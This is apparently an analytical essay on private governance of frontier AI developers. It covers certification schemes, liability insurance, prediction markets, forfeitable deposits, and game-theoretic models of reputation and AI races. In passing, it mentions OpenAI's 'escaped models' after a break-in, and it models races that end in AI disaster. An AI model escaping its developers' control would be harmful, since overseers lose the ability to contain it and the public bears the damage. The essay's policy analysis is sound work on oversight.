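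*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary certification scheme for AI developers. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish standards and audit developers once a year. As a reward for joining, certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users did with their models. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to cheat someone, the victim could sue the fraudster but not the developer. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so it would not have protected OpenAI from lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in.

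Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators don't pay for frauds that people commit by phone. He also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards, because judges and juries lack expertise and only about half the money paid out reaches victims. But a developer that no longer has to pay for strangers' losses has less reason to prevent them. The private body's standards would have to replace that incentive, which they could do only if its threat to withdraw approval were credible.

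The private body could end one developer's protection. If the body itself were negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and all the developers it had certified would lose their protection at once. Ball intends this to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body, since each would suffer for the others' failures. He concedes that the rule is crude. It might also encourage developers to join the same body, because if all the large ones did, the commission might not dare to expose the whole industry to lawsuits overnight. Ball also suggests weaker forms of protection. Protection could stop at, say, $500 million of property damage, or courts could merely presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care until a claimant showed otherwise.

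Lawmakers have taken up similar ideas, using the term independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, wants government-authorised verifiers to assess outcomes such as child safety, data privacy and human control of AI systems. A certified developer would be presumed to have met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*.

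The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bills differ in what they offer developers. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. Connecticut passed a law in the spring that sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help a company in court without fully protecting it. The federal FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. The risk is greatest where a certificate brings legal protection, because a weak audit would then leave victims worse off than no audit.

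In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers fund. FINRA writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, and the SEC supervises it. By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Such a body would have expertise that governments lack, but its members would be writing their own rules. Brokers also have reason to obey FINRA because the law generally requires those who deal with the public to belong, whereas an AI developer could leave a voluntary body and keep selling its models.

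One certificate already exists without any new law. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, publishes a standard called AIUC-1 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Certification involves testing against thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, with further tests at least every quarter, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, launched a joint certification in October 2026. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a long-established review of how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

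The quarterly tests partly solve the problem of stale findings, and the accountants belong to a large profession with experience of audits. But AIUC both writes its standard and accredits the auditors who apply it. The certificate also covers what a business buying an agent wants to know, so a customer-service agent could pass even if the developer of its underlying model had weak defences against theft or ran dangerous experiments on unreleased models.

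| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who pays | What the company gains | Who can withdraw approval | Needs a statute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Government sets the outcomes and private regulators the detailed rules | Developer | Compliance with a legal duty | The private regulator; government can revoke its licence | Yes |
| Ball's opt-in certificate | Licensed private body | Developer | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by users | The private body; the commission can end protection for all its clients | Yes |
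| Verification organisation | State sets the outcomes and verifiers test for them | Developer | Compliance with a legal duty (FRONTIER Act) or a stronger position in court (Connecticut) | The verifier; the state can revoke its licence | Yes |
| Self-regulatory body like FINRA | The body, under government supervision | Member companies | Membership and public trust | The body | To make membership compulsory |
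| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | AIUC and the AICPA | Company that sells the agent | A certificate to show customers | The certifiers | No |

### How an insurer would price an audit finding

In every row of the table, the companies under review pay for the review, directly or through a membership body. The Institute for Law and AI essay argues that a verifier that a developer chooses and pays has a financial reason to be lenient, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. A verifier still collects its fee if it passes a careless developer, but an insurer that makes the same mistake may have to pay for the damage out of its own capital, so it has a reason to find out how careful the developer is.

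Suppose a developer's insurance policy pays up to $500 million if criminals steal a model and use it to harm others. An insurer that puts the chance of a full claim at 2% a year expects to pay out $10 million a year. It adds 30% for costs and profit and charges $13 million. An auditor then finds that too many employees can copy the model. If the insurer believes that tighter controls would halve the risk, it can offer to halve the premium to $6.5 million. Controls that cost $4 million a year would save the developer more than they cost, even if all the potential victims were outside the company. Without the audit, the insurer couldn't tell whether the controls existed and would have no reason to cut the price.

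Insurance also creates moral hazard, which insurers can limit by making customers bear part of each loss, monitoring their behaviour, and refusing claims when they break the policy's terms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, who works for AIUC, argues that insurance reduces harm only when these measures outweigh the moral hazard. The paper cites both successes and failures. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply only superficially and hide information.

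The examples that favour insurance tend to involve frequent accidents. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Houses burned often enough for an insurer to learn which ones were dangerous. Similarly, car insurers offer safety training and use devices that record how people drive, according to the Institute for Law and AI.

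Insurers have no record of past losses from AI catastrophes to guide their prices. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that charges far too little to cover it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a claim. Its managers may have collected their bonuses and left before a claim comes in. Having capital at stake therefore gives insurers less incentive to price rare accidents correctly than common ones.

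Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. It took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' precautions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS thinks insurers' main problem with AI is that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Audits could help insurers check both, but wouldn't make up for the lack of past claims. Some insurers are trying to leave the market instead. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

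### Losses too large to insure

A limit on an insurance policy's payout weakens the incentive to take precautions most when the possible damage is greatest. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an AI accident that does $50 billion of damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save society an average of $25 million a year. An insurer whose policy stops at $500 million would save only $250,000, so it could offer only a small discount. Raising the limit to $10 billion would increase the insurer's saving to $5 million, but few insurers could afford to write such a policy. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect insurance to help mostly with ordinary risks from using AI, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

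A developer's own wealth sets a similar limit. Reddy, in an essay on AI liability, argues that once potential damages exceed what a company can pay, further spending on safety no longer reduces its expected costs. That is slightly too strong, because a company worth $10 billion would still gain by making a $50 billion accident less likely, since the accident would bankrupt it. But it would gain nothing by reducing the damage from $50 billion to $20 billion, because it would lose everything either way. Trout treats companies' inability to pay for the harm they do as the standard example of a problem that insurance can correct, although insurance corrects it only up to the policy limit.

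The nuclear industry faced the same difficulty, because an accident could cost far more than any one operator owned. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, and insurers formed pools to provide it. AI developers could instead insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Many of the largest US law firms have done this, although they are rivals. An essay on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making each developer pay part of the cost of its competitors' catastrophes, which would give them all a reason to form mutuals and share safety techniques. Members of a mutual would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer would, but each member would have to let its competitors, or inspectors working for those competitors, see how it operates.

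Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from other investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a scheme in which investors place money in a separate fund and the developer pays them regular interest. If a specified kind of catastrophe happens, the investors lose their money, which goes towards paying for the damage. The bond's terms must define the catastrophe, which is harder for AI than for hurricanes.

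Trout concludes that the market is unlikely to produce effective insurance for AI catastrophes by itself. He wants a law that requires a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, but not routine risks, preferably through one specialised mutual. The law would forbid a developer from relying solely on an insurer it owns, because the developer would then be paying for its own accidents. AIUC might profit from such a law, though Trout says the company did not fund his research.

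Compulsory insurance would also depend on liability law, because a liability insurer pays only when its customer owes damages. Ball's proposal would therefore make such insurance less effective. If victims could not sue a certified developer over misuse, its insurer would expect few such claims and have little reason to charge more for weak safeguards against it.

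## Proposed ratings, prediction markets and forfeitable deposits

A developer that victims cannot sue can still lose customers, staff and investors if those people find out how it behaves and care enough to act. Reputational markets would give them public indicators of a developer's trustworthiness, such as a grade from a ratings organisation, a price set by people betting on the developer's conduct, or a deposit that the developer could forfeit.

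### From a grade to a consequence

Ratings are the most developed of these proposals, since anyone can grade a developer without its consent. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes seven criteria, 21 indicators and six grades for developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and explains every score so that others can repeat the assessment. Both grade what companies promise, so a company could score well with a framework that its engineers ignore. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators and covers more of what companies do.

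A grade affects a developer only if somebody buys, works, invests or insures differently because of it. Business customers have the most direct power. Walmart and Apple already impose labour and environmental rules on their suppliers, as Tomei and colleagues point out, and a bank could similarly refuse to buy from any developer graded below B. The bank would have to know that the grade applied to the model it was buying, and care about the risks the grade covered. It is more likely to worry about leaked data and embarrassing errors. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents, found that ten had no documented safety framework, but only five had no documented compliance standard such as SOC 2. Perhaps this is because sellers publish what business customers ask for, though SOC 2 is also much older than any AI safety framework. To keep up sales, some AI companies promise to cover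 customers' losses without limit, according to Tomei and colleagues. Customers with that promise have less reason to look at grades.

Recruits may care about harm to strangers for its own sake. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* notes that employees keep resigning from AI developers because they think the companies spend too little on safety. But those employees had seen the company from inside. To be swayed by a rating, a recruit would have to believe that the rater knew something a friend at the company didn't. A bad grade could also backfire by driving away safety-minded people, leaving the developer with staff who care less about safety.

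Investors would need to know how much a bad grade was likely to cost them. Tomei and colleagues report that 1,395 investors, who manage $59 trillion, have endorsed the UN's Principles for Responsible Investment, which involve considering more than a company's financial accounts. But a fund can consider a reckless developer's grade and still buy its shares if it expects the developer to earn more while other people bear the damage.

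After the Second World War, insurers paid for the development of crashworthiness ratings for cars, according to the Institute for Law and AI. They had a financial reason to care, and plenty of crashes to check the ratings against. The catastrophe bonds described in AI Frontiers would similarly use a grade, from an independent Catastrophic Risk Index that would work like a credit rating. A developer with a worse score would pay investors a higher rate.

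The amounts would be small at first. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand 10% to 14% in return, because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, that would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Even if a bad score doubled a developer's payment, the extra $10 million would be little more than an hour of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At $5 billion of cover, which AI Frontiers suggests is possible within years, the extra payment would still be about half a day's revenue. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger might be greater than developers had assumed. But investors might instead stay away because the bonds would lose money just as AI shares crashed.

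### Betting on a developer's conduct

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 12 cents implies roughly a 12% chance. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, 2026) calls for developers, big technology companies and charities to fund markets on how AI will affect jobs and wages. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI systems with access to developers' internal records forecast disasters, and that a high forecast trigger state regulation. Neither proposal is about whether a developer behaves honestly. A short forum comment, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, suggests subsidising markets on what goes on inside AI companies, but nobody seems to have turned that into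 a full design.

A design would start with the wording of a contract. Abaluck lists what it must fix: the condition under which the forecast applies, the event and its severity, the deadline, the geographical scope, and the part the model must have played. For an imaginary developer called Larkfield, the contract might be:

> The contract pays $1 if, by 31 December 2027, Larkfield is the first to publicly report a critical safety incident, as California law defines it, caused by a model that Larkfield trained. The incident can occur anywhere in the world. Otherwise, the contract pays nothing. If Larkfield releases no new model by 1 June 2027, the exchange refunds all trades. A panel of three named people settles disputes.

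California requires developers to report such incidents to a state office within 15 days, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The contract requires a public report because traders could not see one that stayed in the office's files.

Suppose the price rises from 12 cents in January to 30 cents in May. An insurer that knew nothing about Larkfield's internal affairs could ask for an inspection before renewing the company's policy, and a bank could ask for an explanation before signing a contract. Neither would have to read a safety framework. But a high price could mean that Larkfield is dangerous or that it is honest. A second contract, which pays if an incident at Larkfield becomes public by any route, would help to distinguish between these explanations. If that contract costs 20 cents in January, traders think there is a 12/20, or 60%, chance that Larkfield will be the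 first to report any incident that becomes public. A rival with prices of 5 and 20 cents would score 25% and look less candid.

These prices are only useful if enough people trade. A trader who thinks the true chance of a report is 10%, not 12%, can bet against it for 88 cents and expect to get back 90 cents on average, a gain of 2.3% over the year. She would earn more from a savings account that pays 4%, so she doesn't trade to correct the price. Fradkin and colleagues suggest that sponsors pay people to trade, and name AI developers as natural sponsors. Developers may be suitable sponsors for markets on employment, but Larkfield could stop funding a market that embarrassed it, so an insurer would be a safer sponsor here.

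The best-informed traders would be Larkfield's own staff. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* recounts that prediction markets have courted insiders, arguing that their bets make prices more informative, but OpenAI reportedly fired an employee for betting with confidential information. US authorities arrested a Google engineer in May 2026 for alleged insider trading on the prediction market Polymarket, and he has asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). If insiders don't trade, the price reflects only what outsiders can find out. But outsiders would expect to lose to insiders and might stop trading, much as Akerlof's car buyers do. Abaluck suggests that developers run internal markets and give employees money that they must use to trade, but the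 public would see those prices only if the company published them.

Auditors' employees also have inside information. InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a group of linked Polymarket accounts that won 41 of 42 bets on the quarterly results of companies audited by KPMG and did much worse on companies with other auditors. It also reports that US authorities were preparing charges against a KPMG employee.

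Larkfield could also manipulate the market. If few people were trading, it might push the price from 30 cents to 12 for a few thousand dollars while a large customer was making up its mind. Other traders could profit by correcting the price, but only if they were paying attention. Larkfield could also control the outcome, because it alone decides whether to publish a report. Its contract therefore goes against both pieces of advice from Fradkin and colleagues, who recommend betting on quantities too big for any trader to move, such as employment in a whole occupation, and warn against contracts that depend on one company's voluntary disclosure.

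Even a published report might not settle the bet. On Manifold, where people bet mainly with play money, the market *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* counted only incidents directly attributable to an AI system. One trader objected that nothing would ever qualify. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that people define, classify and report AI incidents inconsistently. If traders had bet on OpenAI, a panel would have had to decide whether its escaped models had caused a reportable incident.

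If a high price drove customers away, Larkfield would have one more reason to keep incidents secret. The second contract helps somewhat because it also counts leaks and victims' complaints, but an incident that never becomes public still looks the same as no incident. A market can't solve that without a legal duty to report or an auditor who can read the company's log.

Prediction markets are least useful for the worst outcomes. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a catastrophe happens, and the chance of that is 5%. If traders expect only a one in five chance that they would survive the catastrophe and still have a working exchange to pay them, they will pay about one cent for the contract instead of five. A contract on human extinction is worth nothing to a trader, however likely extinction is. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes surveying experts instead. Under his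 compulsory government scheme, developers would pay fees based on the experts' estimates of risk. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward experts for honesty by comparing their answers with one another, so they could be scored before any disaster happened.

### Deposits that a developer can lose

A deposit can be used to punish a developer for breaking a promise, even if the breach has not yet done any harm. Larkfield would place money with a bank and name an auditor in advance, and would lose the money if the auditor found that it had broken a specified promise.

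Nobody appears to have published a developed proposal for AI developers to post forfeitable deposits. The closest is *Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical model of companies that deploy AI agents. Each company posts a bond and loses money from it when someone verifies that its agent did harm. The company can lose no more than the bond if the agent stays within authorised limits, but its liability is uncapped if the agent exceeds them.

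Blockchain networks already use forfeitable deposits routinely. In *EigenAI* (2026), an operator that runs AI models for customers puts up a deposit, and other computers can repeat its work. If their output differs from the operator's by a single byte, the operator loses its deposit. Cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − p) × G < p × D

where p is the chance of getting caught, G is the gain from cheating and D is the deposit. Suppose Larkfield has promised six weeks of outside testing before each release, and could make an extra $100 million by skipping it. If the auditor would catch it 20% of the time, the deposit must be more than 0.8 × $100 million ÷ 0.2 = $400 million.

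That formula assumes that a developer caught cheating gains nothing. Larkfield would probably keep the customers it won by releasing early. In that case the deposit must exceed G/p, which is $500 million.

| Chance of detection | Minimum deposit if the developer loses the $100 million gain when caught | Minimum deposit if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $25 million | $125 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $200 million |
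| 20% | $400 million | $500 million |
| 5% | $1.9 billion | $2 billion |

Better audits therefore allow a much smaller deposit. If Larkfield would keep its gain even when caught, raising the chance of detection from 5% to 50% cuts the necessary deposit from $2 billion to $200 million.

Large deposits also make an auditor's mistakes expensive. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced AI training, allows for a 0.5% chance of wrongly failing an honest contractor. If an auditor checked 20 promises a year with that error rate, an honest developer would have nearly a 10% chance of losing its deposit each year. Judging whether a safety test was adequate is harder than comparing two computations, so the real error rate would probably be higher. Larkfield would want a right of appeal and a separate, smaller forfeit for each promise.

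*Frontier AI Auditing* describes rules under which companies that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and fix it can receive reduced penalties, except in some serious or bad-faith cases. A deposit scheme could offer a similar discount to companies that confess. Suppose Larkfield has deposited $500 million and has a 20% chance of getting caught. Hiding a breach costs it $100 million on average, so it will confess only if the penalty for confessing is lower. But then it could break its promise deliberately, gain $100 million from the breach, confess and still come out ahead. The discount would therefore have to exclude deliberate breaches, and the auditor would have to judge what the company intended.

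The agreement must also fix the wording of each promise. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, records that Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". An auditor could check whether training had stopped, but would struggle to judge whether a company had acted promptly enough. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives examples of more precise tests, such as whether a company's rewards for reporting flaws cover its flagship model.

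Larkfield could still break a promise and withdraw its money before anyone noticed. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) proposes keeping a deposit at risk after its owner asks for it back, with the amount at risk shrinking steadily to zero. If that took two years, the amount at risk from a $400 million deposit would fall to $200 million after one year and $100 million after 18 months. Some breaches might take longer than that to discover, so a developer's deposit might have to stay fully at risk for years.

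An auditor would have little reason to find a breach if Larkfield chose and paid it, and too much reason if it received the forfeited money. *Both eyes open* (2023) models an alternative for private regulators, in which the government pays them in advance and takes the money back if they miss an unsafe company. Someone else would have to detect the companies they missed.

Outsiders could also infer something about how careful a developer is from the size of its deposit. If a careful company had a 1% chance each year of losing $500 million through an accidental breach, the deposit would cost it $5 million a year on average. A careless company with a 20% chance would expect to lose $100 million a year, so it would be less willing to put up the money. A careful developer might still hesitate to tie up so much capital while its rivals spent theirs on computing. *Voluntary safety commitments provide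 an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models companies in a race that can promise to act safely and face punishment if they cheat, but the promises bind only if all of them agree. Developers could copy that condition by making each deposit take effect only once their main rivals had paid in too.

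## Theory: when reputation restrains a company, and when it fails among rivals

Most of these schemes need a developer to volunteer something, such as a log, an audit report or a deposit. Economists have worked out when a company will do this without being legally required to, and when the fear of losing customers' trust will keep it honest afterwards. Their results are less encouraging for companies racing each other.

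### Why silence should look like bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued independently in 1981 that companies have strong reasons to publish verifiable facts about their quality. For example, suppose five developers have audit scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and customers pay more for a higher score. If all five keep their scores secret, customers assume each is average, a 3, so the developers with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing. The three silent ones now average 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes. The last two average 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes too. The developer with a 1 can stay silent, but customers can work out its score. Economists call this unravelling.

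If unravelling worked for AI, the state would only need to punish companies for lying about their scores. But unravelling depends on publication costing nothing, on customers caring about the score, and on customers knowing that a company that publishes no score has one. Customers may not care about a score that measures how well a company protects strangers.

Even a modest audit cost can stop the process. Say scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each point is worth $1 million to a developer, and an audit costs $15 million. A developer with a score of 30 nets $15 million if it pays for an audit and publishes the result. If it stays silent, customers assume it has the average score of everyone below 30, which is also worth $15 million. So every developer below 30 stays silent, and customers can't tell which of them scored 29 and which scored 2. A developer may also stay silent because a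 rival might learn secrets from the report.

Silence is also less damning when a company may have nothing to report. If half of the developers had never run the test, customers would value a silent one at about 41, because the untested ones average 50. Every tested developer that scored below 41 could then stay silent and pass as untested. This is a serious problem for AI, because developers often don't know how dangerous their own models are. An audit would prevent this if it established that a developer had run the test, even if it established nothing else.

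Customers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to the other or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Customers of AI companies get plenty of feedback about everyday errors but almost none about catastrophes.

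Publishing can also start a price war, because sellers may have to cut prices to keep customers who can easily compare products. Even a company with a good score may then prefer that nobody publish. Hotz and Xiao conclude that voluntary disclosure can therefore lead to a different result from compulsory disclosure. Dranove and Jin (2010) review the research in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* and report that unravelling often fails in practice, which leaves a role for outside certifiers.

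### What a certifier chooses to reveal

A profit-seeking certifier may not want to reveal much either. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) analyses a certifier that never lies but decides what to publish and what to charge. Suppose the same developers have scores from 0 to 100, worth $1 million a point. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is $25 million. Half of the developers pay, so it collects an average of $12.5 million per developer in the market.

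The certifier can earn more by giving the same certificate to everyone who pays. If all the developers buy one, customers value a certified developer at the average, $50 million, and assume that any developer without a certificate is the worst, worth nothing. Each developer will then pay up to $50 million for the certificate, so the certifier collects four times as much while customers learn nothing. Lizzeri also shows that competition can push certifiers to reveal everything. But his certifiers are honest, so the model leaves out developers who shop around for the most lenient one.

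*Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) compares a profit-seeking certifier with a regulator that wants the market to learn as much as possible. The regulator would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would take it and then face pressure to publish their results. By that reasoning, the public could learn more from a cheap, limited audit of every developer than from a thorough one that only the best developers bought.

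### What a company loses when it cheats

Publishing last year's audit does not commit a developer to anything next year. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), explain why a company might keep promises that no court enforces. Customers pay a trusted company more than its costs, and it loses that extra income if they catch it cheating.

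A simple version of the argument uses four quantities. Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the betting example, can save an amount c by skimping on safety for one period. It earns a trust premium p in every period while customers trust it. If it skimps, customers find out with probability q and never pay the premium again. Larkfield values a dollar next period at a fraction d of a dollar today, so its future premiums are worth

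d·p + d²·p + d³·p + … = d·p/(1 − d)

Skimping gains c for certain and loses those premiums with probability q. Larkfield therefore stays honest if

c ≤ q·d·p/(1 − d)

If the condition holds, skimping in every period doesn't pay either. The table uses a saving of $200 million and a premium of $100 million.

| Value of next period's dollar (d) | Value of future premiums | Chance of detection needed for honesty |
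|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900 million | 22% |
| 0.8 | $400 million | 50% |
| 0.67 | $200 million | 100% |
| 0.5 | $100 million | Not even certain detection is enough |

The value of d depends on how patient Larkfield is and on whether it expects customers' trust to matter next period. Suppose its managers value next year's dollar at 95 cents, but see a 30% chance each year that one developer will pull so far ahead that the contest is over. Then d is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. The future premiums are worth just under $199 million, so Larkfield would skimp even if customers were certain to find out. Reputation least restrains developers that expect somebody to win soon, and these developers may also be building the most dangerous models.

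Rapid growth has the opposite effect. If Larkfield expects its premium to grow by 20% a year while the saving from skimping stays the same, its future premiums are worth about $395 million, and a 51% chance of detection is enough to deter skimping. Reputation therefore restrains a developer more when it expects a growing market with many customers than when it expects a contest with a single winner.

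Audits can help by raising q and by catching cheats sooner. When d is 0.8, if customers take an extra year to find out, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 50% to 62.5%. However, the formula depends on good checks, because a company paid for what auditors measure may neglect what they don't measure.

A deposit or fine, F, adds to what Larkfield loses when it gets caught:

c ≤ q·(F + d·p/(1 − d))

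When d is 0.5 and the chance of detection is 50%, a penalty of $300 million is enough. This penalty works on an impatient company because the loss is immediate. But if skimping would win Larkfield the whole contest, it would gain far more than $200 million, and the penalty would have to be correspondingly larger.

### When the reputation belongs to the whole industry

The example so far assumes that a scandal damages only Larkfield's reputation. If customers can't tell developers apart, they may punish all of them for it. Suppose there are five developers, d is 0.8, and a scandal at Larkfield cuts every developer's premium from $100 million to $80 million. Larkfield loses $80 million of future income, and its four rivals lose $320 million in total. Skimping saves Larkfield $200 million, so it is profitable even if detection is certain, though it leaves the industry as a whole worse off.

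Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) shows how a group's bad reputation can outlast the people who earned it. Newcomers to a distrusted group gain little by behaving well, because outsiders doubt them anyway. So they behave badly and confirm the doubts. Grades for individual companies help break this cycle. An industry can also set up its own certification scheme. According to Dranove and Jin, such a scheme may stop members from free-riding on the group's reputation, but it may also keep competitors out.

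Reputations are also less reliable when the results customers see depend partly on chance. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson, 2004) considers customers who don't know whether a company is careful on principle or only when that is profitable. Under fairly general conditions, a self-interested company can't pass for a principled one for ever. Once customers trust it, a bad result barely changes their minds, so it is tempted to skimp, and over the years they see enough bad results to realise it isn't principled.

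Suppose customers are 95% sure that Larkfield is principled, and that principled developers have an incident in 10% of years and skimping ones in 20%. After one incident, customers would still be 90% sure, because principled developers sometimes have incidents too. If Larkfield kept skimping and had ten incidents in 50 years, they would still be 67% sure. Larkfield could therefore skimp for decades before its reputation faded. An auditor who reads the internal records could discover the skimping much sooner. Even a company known to be self-interested may stay honest if the premium it would lose is large enough.

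### How knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

The honesty condition describes a company and its customers, but a developer also watches its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how that can make matters worse. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

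A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity between teams, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses its safety level once. The model's solution is an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

When nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, the calculation is short. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster, which matters only if the team wins, as it does one time in n when there are n teams. That makes the cost ε/n. The two are equal when

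s = μ/(e·n)

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. It is safer when μ is large, because ability then counts for more than cutting corners. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of ability (μ) | Nobody knows any abilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all abilities |
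|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When everyone knows every team's ability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity (e), so a narrow lead brings a high risk. A team that doesn't know the race is close can't react to it. Knowing no one's ability is the safest condition in every row, but full information isn't always the most dangerous. In the last row, where ability matters little and enmity is moderate, teams are safer knowing everyone's ability than only their own.

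In this model, the harmful information is about ability. An account of a developer's compute would reveal something about its ability, whereas a record of overruled safety objections mainly reveals how it behaves. The model therefore supports showing details of training only to governments, which Kolt and colleagues favour, but not secrecy about safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

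There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind in a simplified race led human participants to develop AI less safely. If real developers behave the same way, a public ranking of their abilities might make the lowest-ranked more reckless.

### When rivals can cooperate

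Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, are more hopeful about openness. They compare what a developer gains from being careful with what it gains from skimping, given how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful.

Say two developers each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both skimp. If only one skimps, it gets 12 and the careful one gets 0. Each does better by skimping whatever the other does, so both skimp and get 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that angry customers cut the gain from skimping alone from 12 to 8. Being careful is then the best response to a careful rival. A developer that sees a probability t of its rival being careful should be careful too if

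10t > 8t + 4(1 − t)

which means that t must exceed two-thirds. If some customers stay loyal to a careful developer, so that it gets 2 instead of 0 when its rival skimps, t need only exceed one-half.

Those changes correspond to two of the five conditions that Askell and colleagues think favour cooperation: little to gain from exploiting a careful rival, and little to lose from being careful alone. The others are high trust, a large benefit when everyone is careful, and a large loss when nobody is. Companies build trust by being open about their intentions and actions. Close competition and very rapid progress make cooperation harder, because companies have more to gain by pulling ahead and fewer chances to reward good behaviour or punish bad behaviour. Askell and colleagues also admit that real companies may disagree about what counts as careful, so nobody may be sure who cheated.

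Some writers deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, a developer might benefit from slowing down, but it would have to believe that its rivals saw the race the same way.

### Stopping a race when news travels slowly

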